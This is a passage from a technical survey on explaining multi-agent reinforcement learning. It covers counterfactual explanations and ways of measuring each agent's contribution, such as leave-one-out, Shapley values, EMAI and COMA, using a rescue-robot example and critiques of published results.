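The same thing can happen on a simple grid. Robot 3 is in column 2, row 1, and the operator asks why it doesn't recharge. A charging point is one square away, in column 3, row 1, but a wall runs between columns 2 and 3, and its only gap is at row 6. The robot would have to go up five squares, across one and down five, eleven steps in total. Another charging point is three squares up, in column 2, row 4, with nothing in the way.

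A method that compares coordinates will produce the explanation that the robot would recharge if it were one square to the right. This is true, but an operator who wants the robot to recharge should send it to the other charger. The longer route is also less reliable. If debris makes each step fail with probability 0.1, every step succeeds 31% of the time on the eleven-step route and 73% of the time on the three-step route.

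Unreachable states can still be useful. A developer who wants to know whether the robot reacts to charging points can put it on either one in a simulator, regardless of the wall. The wall matters when someone treats the explanation as advice or as a forecast.

Counterfactual explanations can also differ in tense. "If your income had been higher, the bank would have approved the loan" is about the past, and "if you increase your income, the bank will approve it" is about the future. (Psychologists call the second a prefactual.) For a classifier the two are equivalent, because the model does not represent time. For robot 3 they differ, because an explanation about the past has to change earlier moves, while one about the future has to start from where the robot is now.

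### Searching by steps

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for sequences of actions that lead from the current state to one in which the agent would do what the user asked about. They score each sequence on three measures, and lower is better for all of them:

- Reachability is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Fidelity, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this field, is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would choose these actions. An explanation in which the agent picks up a red key is misleading if it nearly always prefers the blue one.
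- Stochastic certainty is 1 minus the probability that the agent takes the desired action at the end. The program estimates this by running the sequence ten times in simulation.

Here are the scores for the two charging points, if the search allows up to 20 steps and the agent would choose each required move with probability 0.8:

| | Column 3, row 1 | Column 2, row 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in coordinates | 1 | 3 |
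| Steps | 11 | 3 |
| Reachability | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Fidelity | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Stochastic certainty | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sum | 2.15 | 0.91 |

The charging point that is further away in coordinates scores much better. The length of the sequence affects this sum more than once, because each extra step also lowers the probability of the whole sequence.

The program builds a tree with the current state at the root and a branch for each action. In each of 300 rounds, it picks a state that looks promising or that it has rarely explored, tries every action there and scores the results. It then discards the states where the agent wouldn't take the desired action and returns the remaining one with the lowest sum. This requires the policy and a simulator that can start from the state in question. Gajcin and Dusparic say the method works for any agent, but the fidelity measure also needs Q-values or action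 probabilities.

They compared it with GANterfactual-RL on two small grids. In the first, an agent has to shoot a dragon while trees and walls grow back. In the second, Frozen Lake, the agent may fail to move when on ice.

| | Dragon: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
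| Realistic states | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent takes the desired action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Reachability | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Stochastic certainty | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than they seem. RACCER optimizes these measures directly, and a GANterfactual-RL state got the worst possible score of 1 whenever a search from the original state didn't find it. The third row is more informative, even though RACCER reaches 100% by discarding every state in which the agent would not take the action asked about. About half of the states from GANterfactual-RL failed this test, although the method was designed for images, not grids. Most of the questions RACCER left unanswered were about actions that a well-trained agent would never take. It missed a possible answer in 43 of 500 cases on the first grid and 5 of 400 on the second.

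The benefit to people was smaller. In a study with 121 participants, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's next action correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw the other method's explanations. When asked to choose between a cheap agent and a fast one, 53% of the RACCER group and 59% of the other group chose correctly, not much better than chance. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either method helped.

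### Bikes in New York

Both grids are tiny, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests the methods on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. One agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations, based on 38 features such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. The paper also adds two faster versions of RACCER that replace the tree with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best sequences so far. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, while RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and changes what the agent did.

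| | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 14 hours | under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | none | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

An operator with a minute to decide could use only GANterfactual-RL or RACCER-Advance. Nearly one in five GANterfactual-RL explanations breaks a basic rule, for example by showing a station with more bikes than it has room for. A program could filter these out, since the rules are simple.

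All four methods produced answers to 99% of the questions, but the questions were easy because any change of action would count, even moving six bikes instead of seven. The answers are also hard to read. Even the sparsest ones change about 12 of the 38 features, and nobody tested whether people could understand them.

### What else could have been different

So far only features of the state have changed, and the result has been a different action. In their earlier survey, Gajcin and Dusparic take the five causes of behaviour from Dazeley and colleagues and combine them with three kinds of result: a different action, a different plan or a different policy. The table applies their scheme to robot 3, with features standing for perception and objectives for disposition.

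| What changes | Different action | Different plan | Different policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | With a full battery, it would have gone upstairs now | With a full battery, it would have searched both floors | With a heat sensor, it would search every building by temperature |
| Goal | If it had been leaving, it would have turned left | If it had been leaving, it would have taken the shortest way out | If its job were to map buildings, it would visit every room |
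| Objective | If speed had mattered more, it would have entered the smoke | If speed had mattered more, it would have cut through the kitchen | If speed mattered more, it would take short cuts everywhere |
| Event | If the door hadn't jammed, it would have gone straight on | If the door hadn't jammed, it would have searched the ward first | If doors never jammed, it would never keep a way back open |
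| Expectation | If it hadn't had to give way, it would have entered the stairwell | If it hadn't had to give way, it would have used the main stairs | If it never had to give way, it would always use the main stairs |

Non-experts are more likely to ask about plans than about single actions. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car is more likely to ask why it took the longer road than why it turned the wheel by two degrees. Gajcin and Dusparic imagine a taxi explaining that it is picking up someone else first and would otherwise have taken the shorter route.

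Most of what the table lists is still at the research stage. Methods such as RACCER and GANterfactual-RL change only the state. To change a goal, the explainer needs an agent that takes its goal as an input. Recorded runs are little help, because they don't show what the agent would have done in the same state with a different goal. It also isn't obvious how to compare different kinds of change, such as whether changing the goal is a bigger change than changing three features.

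### Better actions in the same episode

After a failed mission, an investigator may care more about what robot 3 could have done better than about why it acted as it did. This question concerns a counterfactual outcome, so the explainer keeps the starting state, changes the actions and examines the resulting return.

Tsirtsis and colleagues look for a better sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most k actions. That works for a choice between left and right but not for amounts, such as a dose of insulin, where a tiny change and a huge one would both count as one changed action. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure the distance between two sequences by adding up the relative changes:

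D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

Here aₜ is the recorded action at step t, a′ₜ is the new one, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 1 to 1.1 units adds about 0.1 to the distance, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 1. If δ is 0.01, giving 0.1 units where the patient originally got none adds 10, so the formula strongly favours adjusting existing doses over adding new ones.

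In an example from Dong and colleagues, one hour of a simulated diabetes patient's treatment has a return of 12.8. An alternative with slightly different doses has a return of 13.7, at a distance D of 1.13 from the original. It also follows a doctor's rule to give exactly 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. To find such alternatives, Dong and colleagues train a new policy that receives the usual rewards and, at the end of each run, a penalty proportional to D. A single policy can generate alternatives for a whole set of recorded runs.

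They also tested the method on a simulated moon lander, where it found a better sequence for 81% of recorded runs, with ten attempts per run. However, rerunning the old policy without new training found one for 61%, so a higher return is weak evidence that the agent had been making a mistake. When the researchers added a rule that switched the engines off whenever the lander was drifting slowly sideways, success fell to 31%.

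In an uncertain environment, a new run may also go better through luck alone. Tsirtsis and colleagues address this with a structural causal model, which lets them replay the episode with the same luck. Dong and colleagues do not need such a model, but their alternatives show what tends to work from the same starting point and can't establish what would have happened in the original episode.

### A slightly better or worse agent

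Another approach changes the whole policy. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, look for the smallest change to a policy that would raise or lower its average return to a chosen target. They minimize

|J(π) − R| + k·D(π₀, π)

where J(π) is the new policy's average return, R is the target, and D measures how much its action probabilities differ from those of the original policy π₀.

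One of their moon landers had an average return of 50. It started slowly, dropped quickly in the second half and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target return of 100, the new policy came down evenly and landed further left, between the flags. With a target of 0, it started fast, went into free fall and landed outside the flags. A walking robot originally knelt on its right leg. It walked upright with a higher target and knelt even more with a lower one. Comparing these versions can show a developer which habits lower the agent's return.

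The change may not be the smallest one, though. Staying close to the original policy kept the program from reaching its target, so Deshmukh and colleagues replace π₀ with the latest version every few updates. The final policy can therefore end up far from the original, even though each stage stays close to the one before. Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that if the target is the highest possible return, the procedure is equivalent to a common type of ordinary training. In that case, the method produces a better agent, but someone still has to work out what it does differently. The method also requires new training runs in a simulator for every target.

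### Two actions side by side

A user who asks why robot 3 took the stairs instead of the corridor has named the alternative, so the explainer can compare what each choice leads to without searching for a changed state. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method by van der Waa and colleagues that simulates both choices for a fixed number of steps, translates the states into terms such as "in a trap", and reports what happens on one path but not the other.

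Juozapaitis and colleagues compare rewards instead. They split the reward into meaningful parts and train the agent to estimate a separate Q-value for each part. The separate values add up to the ordinary Q-value. For robot 3 they might look like this:

| | Casualties found | Time | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 9 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
| Corridor | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Difference | +5 | −2 | −2 | +1 |

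The robot takes the stairs because the expected benefit of finding more casualties there outweighs the extra time and the risk of damage. When the reward has many parts, the table would get long, so Juozapaitis and colleagues show only the critical reasons for and against.

If the agent always picks the action with the highest total, this explanation is exact, because the agent compares these numbers. The numbers may still be inaccurate. If the true figure for damage on the stairs is −4, the corridor would have been better, but the table at least shows the operator which estimate to question. The main drawback is that developers have to train the agent this way from the start.

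*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by using a simulator and a language model. The language model rewrites the reward function's code to return each part of the reward separately, and the simulator then shows how much of each part the agent collects and when. The system also answers "what if" questions in plain language. Its test case was an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in four connected tanks at the right level. A user can ask what would happen if a pump ran at a fixed voltage, if the agent acted more cautiously, or if a completely different controller, coded by the language model, replaced it.

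For "more cautious", the system moves each action only part of the way towards the recorded one. Suppose the agent raised a voltage from 2 to 4 in one step. With a smoothing factor of 0.3, the voltage goes to 2.6, then 3.02, then 3.31. This is a reasonable reading of "cautious", but an engineer might have meant lower voltages.

GPT-4.1, the best language model tested, matched 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right type of explanation. This shows that people don't need to know which method to ask for. It doesn't show that they understand the answers, because Kim and colleagues themselves judged the texts and tested the system on only one simulated plant. They call the system multi-agent because several copies of a language model share the work, but it explains the policy of a single agent.

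### When the other robots have to fit

Suppose the operator asks what robot 1 would have had to observe to go and help robot 3. The explainer tries altered inputs on robot 1's policy and finds that a distress message from robot 3 would have been enough. This is correct for robot 1's network, but if the robots share a radio channel, robot 2 would have received the message too and might have left the fire. Robot 3 would also have had a reason to send the message, so it would have been somewhere else and observed different things. Changing only robot 1's input ignores these other differences, just as giving the loan applicant a Master's degree without making her older ignores the time it takes to earn one.

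The explainer therefore has to change the whole team's situation and work out what each robot would have observed. It also has to change earlier events, because each robot acts on its history. The altered histories must all fit one course of events, in which every message a robot receives was sent by another robot.

RACCER's search would guarantee this, since it only visits states that the simulator can produce, but the number of possible sequences rises steeply with the number of robots. One robot with five actions has 125 possible three-step sequences, while three such robots have 125 joint actions at every step and almost two million three-step sequences. Sequences that require moves from more robots also tend to be less likely. If each robot would choose each required move with probability 0.8, a three-step sequence has a probability of 51% for one robot and 13% for three. A search that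 penalizes unlikely sequences will therefore tend to avoid explanations in which the robots cooperate, unless someone adjusts the weights.

To run such a search, the explainer needs every robot's policy and memory, a simulator that can start from any situation of the whole team, and logs that share a clock. With only robot 1's policy and log, it can still report how robot 1 would react to a message, which a developer can use to test that robot. But if an operator relies on this report and sends a false distress call to move robot 1, robot 2 may leave the fire as well.

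## Measuring how much each agent contributed

An operator planning the next mission may want to know whether robot 3 was worth sending. In the earlier scoring example, the rescue team earned 8 points, 5 for the beam and 1 for each of the other three tasks. The points go to the whole team, so the logs don't record how many robot 3 earned.

### Leave one out, or add one at a time

The simplest test, called leave-one-out, is to run the mission again without one robot and see how far the reward falls. The team loses 1 point without robot 3, and 6 points if either robot 1 or robot 2 is missing. Like the robots' separate feature scores, this test counts the beam twice.

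When robots duplicate each other's work, leave-one-out has the opposite problem and gives them too little credit. Suppose either of two robots can search a building alone for 10 points, and the pair still earns only 10 if both go. Removing either robot leaves the total at 10, so each gets a score of 0, even though the team would earn nothing if both were removed.

The Shapley value avoids both problems. A robot's Shapley value is the average amount the payoff rises when it joins the team, taken over every order in which the robots could join one at a time. Whichever of the two duplicates joins first adds 10 and the other adds 0, so each gets 5. In the rescue team, robot 1 adds 1 point if it joins before robot 2 and 6 points if it joins after, because the two can then lift the beam. Each happens in half of the orders, so robot 1 gets 3.5 points. Robot 2 also gets 3.5, and robot 3 gets 1 because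 it always adds 1.

In symbols, the Shapley value of robot i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group of robots S, which game theorists call a coalition, that doesn't include robot i. The team has n robots, the coalition has |S|, and v(S) is the payoff that the coalition earns by itself. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before robot i. For robot 2 and the coalition that contains only robot 1, it is 1/6, because only the order 1, 2, 3 fits out of the six possible orders.

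| | Team's payoff | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue team | 8 | 6, 6 and 1 | 3.5, 3.5 and 1 |
| Two duplicate robots | 10 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

Shapley values add up to the full team's payoff minus what an empty team would earn. Robots that contribute equally to every coalition get equal values, and a robot that never adds anything gets zero. These properties make the Shapley value a fair way to divide credit, but it is a poor forecast of what happens when a robot is withdrawn. Each duplicate has a Shapley value of 5, yet withdrawing one doesn't change the payoff, and withdrawing the other as well lowers it by 10. Leave-one-out is the better measure for an operator who wants to know whether she can spare one robot.

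SHAP applies the same formula to a prediction, with the input features as players. *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) instead treats the agents as players and the team's reward as the payoff, which is closer to Shapley's original theory. This takes much more computation, because removing a robot means simulating a whole episode, or many episodes if chance plays a part, while hiding a feature only means running the model again on an altered input. Robot 1 may also behave quite differently if robot 2 is not at the beam, whereas hiding one feature leaves the others unchanged.

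### Three ways to remove an agent

A team of n agents has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is over a million for 20 agents. Heuillet and colleagues therefore use a Monte Carlo estimate, which means that they average over random samples:

1. Draw a random coalition that includes the agent.
2. Run one episode with this coalition and one with the same coalition minus the agent.
3. Repeat this M times and average the differences in reward.

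This takes 2M episodes per agent. With M = 1,000 and 20 agents, that is 40,000 episodes, while running every coalition 1,000 times would take about a billion. For three agents the reduction is small, from 8,000 episodes to 6,000. The average is a Shapley value only if the program draws coalitions in the proportions given by the formula, for example by putting the agents in random order and taking all those ahead of the agent being measured. On a six-core desktop processor, 1,000 samples for five agents took about 10 hours.

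Heuillet and colleagues first tested Shapley values on a game in which three predators chase a faster prey. When they gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the Shapley values ranked them in order of speed, and the faster predators also caught the prey more often. For the two faster predators, the sampled values differed from the exact ones by 8% on average. The slowest predator's differed by 53%, but its value was so close to zero that the percentage means little.

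The contribution scores agree with the number of catches, which is reassuring but also means that counting catches would have been enough. A contribution score is more useful when it differs from the catch count, for example when one predator drives the prey towards another and never catches anything itself.

Most simulations don't allow an agent to be removed, so a program has to choose actions for the missing agent. Heuillet and colleagues compared random actions, no action, and actions taken from a randomly chosen teammate in Harvest, a game in which six agents gather apples and a tree stops producing if they strip it bare. Under each rule, the agents' contribution scores made sense relative to one another, but the size of the scores changed a lot between rules. On average, an agent's score with no action differed by 73.1 reward units from its score with a teammate's actions. The difference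 between random actions and a teammate's actions was 20.5. The 73.1 gap is large, since the whole team earned about 450, or 90 for each of the five agents that did useful work.

Heuillet and colleagues prefer "no action" substitutes, which stand still. They argue that substitutes moving at random bump into walls and kill trees, and that the resulting losses lower the scores. This can't be the whole explanation if the scores are true Shapley values. Shapley values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward of a team made up only of substitutes, so lower scores mean that the substitutes earned more. Substitutes that move at random probably run into some apples, while those that stand still get none.

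The "no action" rule measures what the team loses if a robot's motors fail, and the random-action rule measures what it loses if the robot has learned nothing. Neither is quite the same as leaving the robot at the station, because the robot is still there and can block a doorway by standing in it. Under every rule, the remaining robots follow policies they learned with a full team. If robot 1 scores low on its own because it waits at the beam for a partner that never comes, that score doesn't show that a robot trained to work alone would do badly.

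The most useful result came from Harvest, where five of the six agents had similar scores and the sixth scored close to zero. The researchers watched the sixth agent wander around, pick no apples and sometimes hit the edge of the map. When they removed it from the game altogether, the team's reward stayed at about 450. They suggest that training five agents might have been enough, though they didn't train a new team to check.

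Leave-one-out would have found this agent with far fewer runs. Shapley values can also miss agents that the team doesn't need. For example, the two duplicate searchers score 5 each, even though the team needs only one of them.

Heuillet and colleagues stress that their scores are averages over many episodes, so a score of 3.5 for robot 1 doesn't measure what the robot contributed this morning or explain why it turned left.

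### A cheaper score for each step

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, use leave-one-out at every step. Their program copies the simulation once for each agent, replaces that agent's action in its copy with "no action", and notes how the reward for this step changes:

Importance of agent i = (1/T) · Σ (rₜ − rₜ without i)

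The computation needed for these scores grows in proportion to the number of agents, not exponentially. On a foraging game and a warehouse game, the scores correlated strongly with true Shapley values. Mahjoub and colleagues also used the scores to study why one training algorithm did better than another at foraging, and found that the better algorithm's agents contributed more equally. They interpreted this as a higher degree of cooperation, but agents that work separately and equally well would produce the same pattern.

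Each copy runs for only one step, so the score misses any benefit that comes later. If clearing the doorway earned no points of its own, a robot that did nothing else would score zero, even though no robot could have reached the beam until the doorway was clear. As in ordinary leave-one-out, duplicates score zero and shared tasks count twice.

### Whose actions could be random?

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents another method, EMAI, which scores each agent at each step while taking later consequences into account. It is based on the idea that an agent is unimportant at a given moment if it could act at random without affecting the team's reward.

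Trying every combination of random actions would take far too long, so the program learns which ones are harmless. It first runs the trained team 500 times to estimate its average return, J(π). It then gives every agent a partner called a masking agent, which sees the same observation and chooses between two options: let the agent act normally, or "mask" it by replacing its action with a random one. The masking agents learn together, with a central critic, to keep this difference small:

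|J(π) − J(π with masks)|

Masking no agents would make the difference zero, so the masking agents also get a small bonus β for each agent they mask at each step. After training, an agent with a low probability of being masked has high importance.

In the rescue mission, the masking agents should learn to mask robot 3 once it has finished its search, but not robots 1 and 2 while they lift the beam. If the masking bonus β is 0.1, the masking agents gain from masking a robot for one step only when this lowers the team's score by less than about 0.1 points, so a larger bonus makes more robots look unimportant.

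EMAI can also rank identical robots differently. Masking one of the two duplicate searchers loses no points, but masking both loses all 10. The best solution is to mask one and leave the other alone, so EMAI may rate one as important and the other as unimportant.

To measure fidelity, Chen and colleagues pick the most important agent at each step, randomize its action and record the reward for the episode. They then compare the effect with that of randomizing an agent chosen by chance:

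Fidelity ratio = |Rₑ − Rₒ| / |Rᵣ − Rₒ|

Rₒ is the original reward, Rₑ is the reward after randomizing the agent that the explanation picks, and Rᵣ is the reward after randomizing a random agent. If a team normally earns 20 points but drops to 16 with random picks and 12 with EMAI's picks, the ratio of the drops is 8/4 = 2. A ratio below 1 means that picking agents at random would have been better.

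Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two games in which particles have to reach landmarks. EMAI had the highest ratio on all seven tasks, between 11% and 118% above the methods it was compared with. In the largest battle, with 27 units against 30, the other methods did about as well as guessing or worse. One of them, StateMask, was at a disadvantage in comparing agents because it was designed to find the important moments for a single agent.

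The test randomizes actions, as EMAI does during training. A high ratio therefore shows that the masking agents learned their task, but not that the agents they identified as most important would still matter most if someone disturbed the team in another way.

Two further experiments give more independent support. In one, Chen and colleagues added noise to the chosen agent's observations instead of changing its actions. Disrupting the agents EMAI chose again caused the largest losses on all seven tasks. But this experiment still measures only the effect of disrupting an agent, and an agent that is easy to harm may not be a good one to improve.

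The other experiment tried to repair the policies. The researchers collected what important agents had observed and done in high-scoring episodes. Whenever the currently most important agent faced a similar observation but was about to do something else, the program substituted the recorded action. These are the average gains in reward, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Task | EMAI | Best of the other methods |
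|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, mixed units | +0.75 (0.24) | +0.37 (0.13) |
| StarCraft, 27 units against 30 | +1.11 (0.12) | +0.90 (0.22) |
| StarCraft, 8 units | +0.92 (0.56) | +0.71 (0.41) |
| Football, counter-attack | +1.44 (0.50) | +0.07 (0.64) |
| Football, three against one and a goalkeeper | +0.33 (0.41) | +0.03 (0.42) |
| Particles, spreading out | +12.57 (0.77) | +10.56 (1.39) |
| Particles, with communication | +0.72 (1.11) | +0.24 (1.04) |

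This is better evidence, because EMAI's training did not reward it for finding agents worth repairing. The counter-attack result is striking, but elsewhere the advantage is often modest, and on two tasks the standard deviation is larger than the gain. The experiment also does not compare EMAI with repairing an agent chosen at random. In the particle game where the agents spread out, every method's repairs gained at least 8 points, so much of the benefit there may come from the recorded actions rather than from choosing the right agent.

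Chen and colleagues also showed 36 people replays in which different methods had marked the important agents. Of these, 75% said EMAI's marks matched intuition best, and 58% thought EMAI helped identify flaws in the team's strategy. Matching intuition is an odd standard for an explanation, since people learn most from explanations that correct their intuition. In the largest battle, EMAI marked the units on the flanks, which were spreading out to surround the enemy. Chen and colleagues say this tactic is hard to spot by watching which units hit and get hit.

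### Credit during training

Training algorithms also have to work out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward, because an agent can't improve without feedback on whether its own action helped. Researchers call this credit assignment. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced a well-known method called COMA. Earlier methods compared the reward with what the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action. That usually requires extra simulations, and the right default is often unclear.

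COMA uses a central critic to estimate Q-values for the team's joint actions. It holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares the Q-value of what the agent did with the average over everything it might have done, weighted by its own policy:

Advantage = Q(s, all actions) − Σ π(a′ | h) · Q(s, same actions, but with a′ for this agent)

Suppose robot 2 is at the fire and has three options:

| Robot 2's action | Probability | Q-value | Advantage |
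|---|---|---|---|
| Put out the fire | 0.5 | 8 | +2.1 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 5 | −0.9 |
| Leave | 0.2 | 2 | −3.9 |

The weighted average is 5.9, so putting out the fire has an advantage of 2.1, and training makes it more likely.

These numbers are poor explanations of a robot's contribution because they shrink as the robot learns. Once robot 2 always puts out the fire, the weighted average is 8 and the robot's advantage is 0, however much the team depends on it. The advantage compares an action with the robot's usual behaviour, but an operator who asks about contribution wants to know how much worse off the team would be without the robot.

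*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) estimates each agent's contribution by replacing the actions of groups of agents with default actions and measuring how the central critic's estimate changes. It then uses these changes to calculate approximate Shapley values. Agents trained on these credits did better in StarCraft II than agents trained with earlier methods, especially in the hardest battles. Someone who had kept the critic could also compute such credits after training, without a simulator. However, if the critic was trained mostly on examples of robots cooperating, its estimates may be inaccurate when two of them stand still.

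*COSAC* (2026) avoids extra runs by assuming that each agent's action adds a fixed amount to the team's expected reward. A single regression on recorded joint actions and rewards then gives each agent's share. Suppose the records for the duplicate searchers contain equal numbers of missions in which both work, only the first works, only the second works, and neither works. The regression gives each robot 5 points, the same as the Shapley value, but it also predicts 12.5 points when both work and 2.5 when neither does. If both robots worked in every recorded mission, as is often the case in logs from a well-trained team, the regression can't separate their shares because the records contain no variation to compare.

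In some teams, even leave-one-out isn't possible for every agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train pairs of language models in which a Thinker writes down its reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. They credit the Thinker with the difference between the pair's result and the Solver's result alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so they credit it with a mixture of the two results. Compared with giving both models the same reward, this raised one pair's accuracy from 75.4% to 77.6% on one set of mathematics problems and lowered it from 57.5% to 45% on another.

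*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) combines training with explanation. It gives each agent a mask that learns where the agent's actions could be random, and the agents exchange information about masked states while they train. An agent can then spend less time testing situations that a teammate has already tested. The paper is inconsistent about which states the agents share. In the main text, they share the states where an agent acted at random, but in an appendix they share the states where its mask score was high, which are the ones where it kept to its policy.

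To check the explanations, Maliha and Hougen randomized actions at the moments that each method had marked as critical. In the video game Pong, rewards fell by 15.1% with MAGIC-MASK and by 12.4% with StateMask. In a football scenario with three attackers, they fell by 3.25 points with MAGIC-MASK and by 2.00 with EMAI. This test has the same weakness as the similar one used for EMAI. MAGIC-MASK also produces a list of critical moments for each agent, which doesn't show which agent contributed most. In Pong, each agent plays in its own copy of the game, so the agents have no joint result to divide. The experiments used at most four agents and assumed that every message arrived.

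### A learned model instead of a simulator

Most of these methods rerun the environment with changes. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) instead proposes learning a causal model from logs and making the changes in that model. The program predicts what would have happened if an agent had acted at random, calculates Shapley values, and generates sentences such as "Agent 2 contributed 52% to the outcome". It also measures synergy, which is how much a group achieves beyond the sum of what its members achieve individually.

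This would suit a robot team whose simulator no longer exists, but the evidence for it is weak. Weinberg tested MACIE on four small environments with two or three agents each, for 90 episodes in total, and the agents followed simple hand-set rules instead of learned policies. Seven of the ten agents had negative scores, which means acting at random would have been better. To save time, the program samples 12 to 15 coalitions, although teams of this size have only four or eight. The claim that MACIE runs 50 to 100 times faster than existing causal methods rests on run times Weinberg estimated from other publications.

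The synergy measure for pairs has a more basic problem, which is that it can label cooperating agents as interfering and redundant agents as cooperating. It takes the loss from removing both agents and subtracts the loss from removing each one separately. A positive result is supposed to indicate cooperation, and a negative one interference or redundancy. For robots 1 and 2 in the rescue team, which need each other, removing both lowers the score by 7 points and removing either lowers it by 6, so the result is 7 − 6 − 6 = −5. For the duplicate searchers, which do the same job, the result is 10 − 0 − 0 = +10.

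### The ranking depends on the intervention

How much does the choice of substitute matter outside a game about apples? Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, studied this with teams of language-model agents that plan, search documents, do office tasks or write code. The agents hadn't learned their jobs together by trial and error, but the problem of dividing a joint result is the same. The researchers compared four ways of intervening on an agent:

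- remove it and run the team again
- ask a language model to judge what would happen without it
- replace its underlying model with another one
- give it an improved prompt

In a planning task, Lu and colleagues measured how evenly credit was spread among agents in teams with a coordinator, on a scale from 0 (one agent gets all the credit) to 1 (all agents get the same). The score was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they replaced the agents' models instead. Removing the coordinator can stop the whole team from working, so the coordinator gets a large share of the credit under this method even if another model could coordinate just as well.

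Asking a language model to predict the result of removing an agent required the fewest resources, but it didn't work. On the planning task, the judges' predictions disagreed with real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success when the reduced team failed. More capable judges weren't consistently better. An operator has the same reason to be wary of a chatbot that uses the robots' logs to explain how the mission would have gone without robot 2.

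For choosing which agents to change, leave-one-out did nearly as well as Shapley values while using between a half and a twelfth as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). The two methods' rankings had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the intervention. They agreed much less on the office tasks, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.50. The team for those tasks showed the duplicate-robot problem in a working system. Two of its agents had the same role, and adding the second brought no further gain, so leave-one-out gave most of the agents scores near zero.

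The best score depends on how it will be used. Lu and colleagues compared ways to choose which agent's prompt to improve. Choosing by the effect of removing each agent led to an average success rate of 44.2%, while choosing by the effect of improving each agent's prompt led to 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with Shapley values. For the rescue team, an operator deciding which robot to leave at the station should measure the effect of removing each robot, while a developer deciding which policy to retrain should measure the effect of giving each robot a better policy.

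How much an agent contributed also depends on how success is measured. Lu and colleagues studied a team of medical agents and found that the agents that helped most with diagnosis were often not the ones that helped most with ethical questions. When they replaced the models behind three agents, the ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and diagnostic accuracy stayed the same. When they removed agents instead, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points. In a team of robots, the one that contributes most to speed could likewise contribute least to safety.

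### What an explainer has to collect

| Method | Result | Simulator | Reward data | Control over the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One average score per agent | Yes | Team total for each episode | Remove or override one agent at a time |
| Shapley values by sampling | One average score per agent | Yes, 2M episodes per agent | Team total for each episode | Remove or override any group |
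| Leave-one-out at each step | One average score per agent | Yes, with a copy for every agent | Team reward at each step | Override one action at a time |
| EMAI | A score per agent and step | Yes, to train the masking agents | Team reward at each step | Override any agents' actions |
| COMA's advantage | Credit for one action | Not if the critic is available | Only in training | None, but it needs the policy and the whole team's histories |
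| MACIE | Average scores and synergy | No, if the learned model is accurate | Outcomes of the logged episodes | None, but it needs joint logs with a common clock |
| MAGIC-MASK | Critical moments for each agent | Yes, during training | Each agent's reward at each step | Full control of training |

EMAI doesn't need access to the inside of any network, so it could work for robots from several makers, as long as someone can run all their policies in one simulator and override their actions. Of these scores, only COMA's advantage can be computed from the logs of a single mission. The others need a second mission for comparison, such as the same fire without robot 3, but a real fire can't be repeated and the log covers only one mission.

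The reward may also be missing, since robots in the field don't need one to act. Somebody then has to decide what to measure, such as casualties found or minutes taken, and that decision can change how the agents rank. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Shapley values to the effects of actions and considers dividing up the range of choices open to agents instead of the reward.

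## How one agent's action or failure spreads through a team

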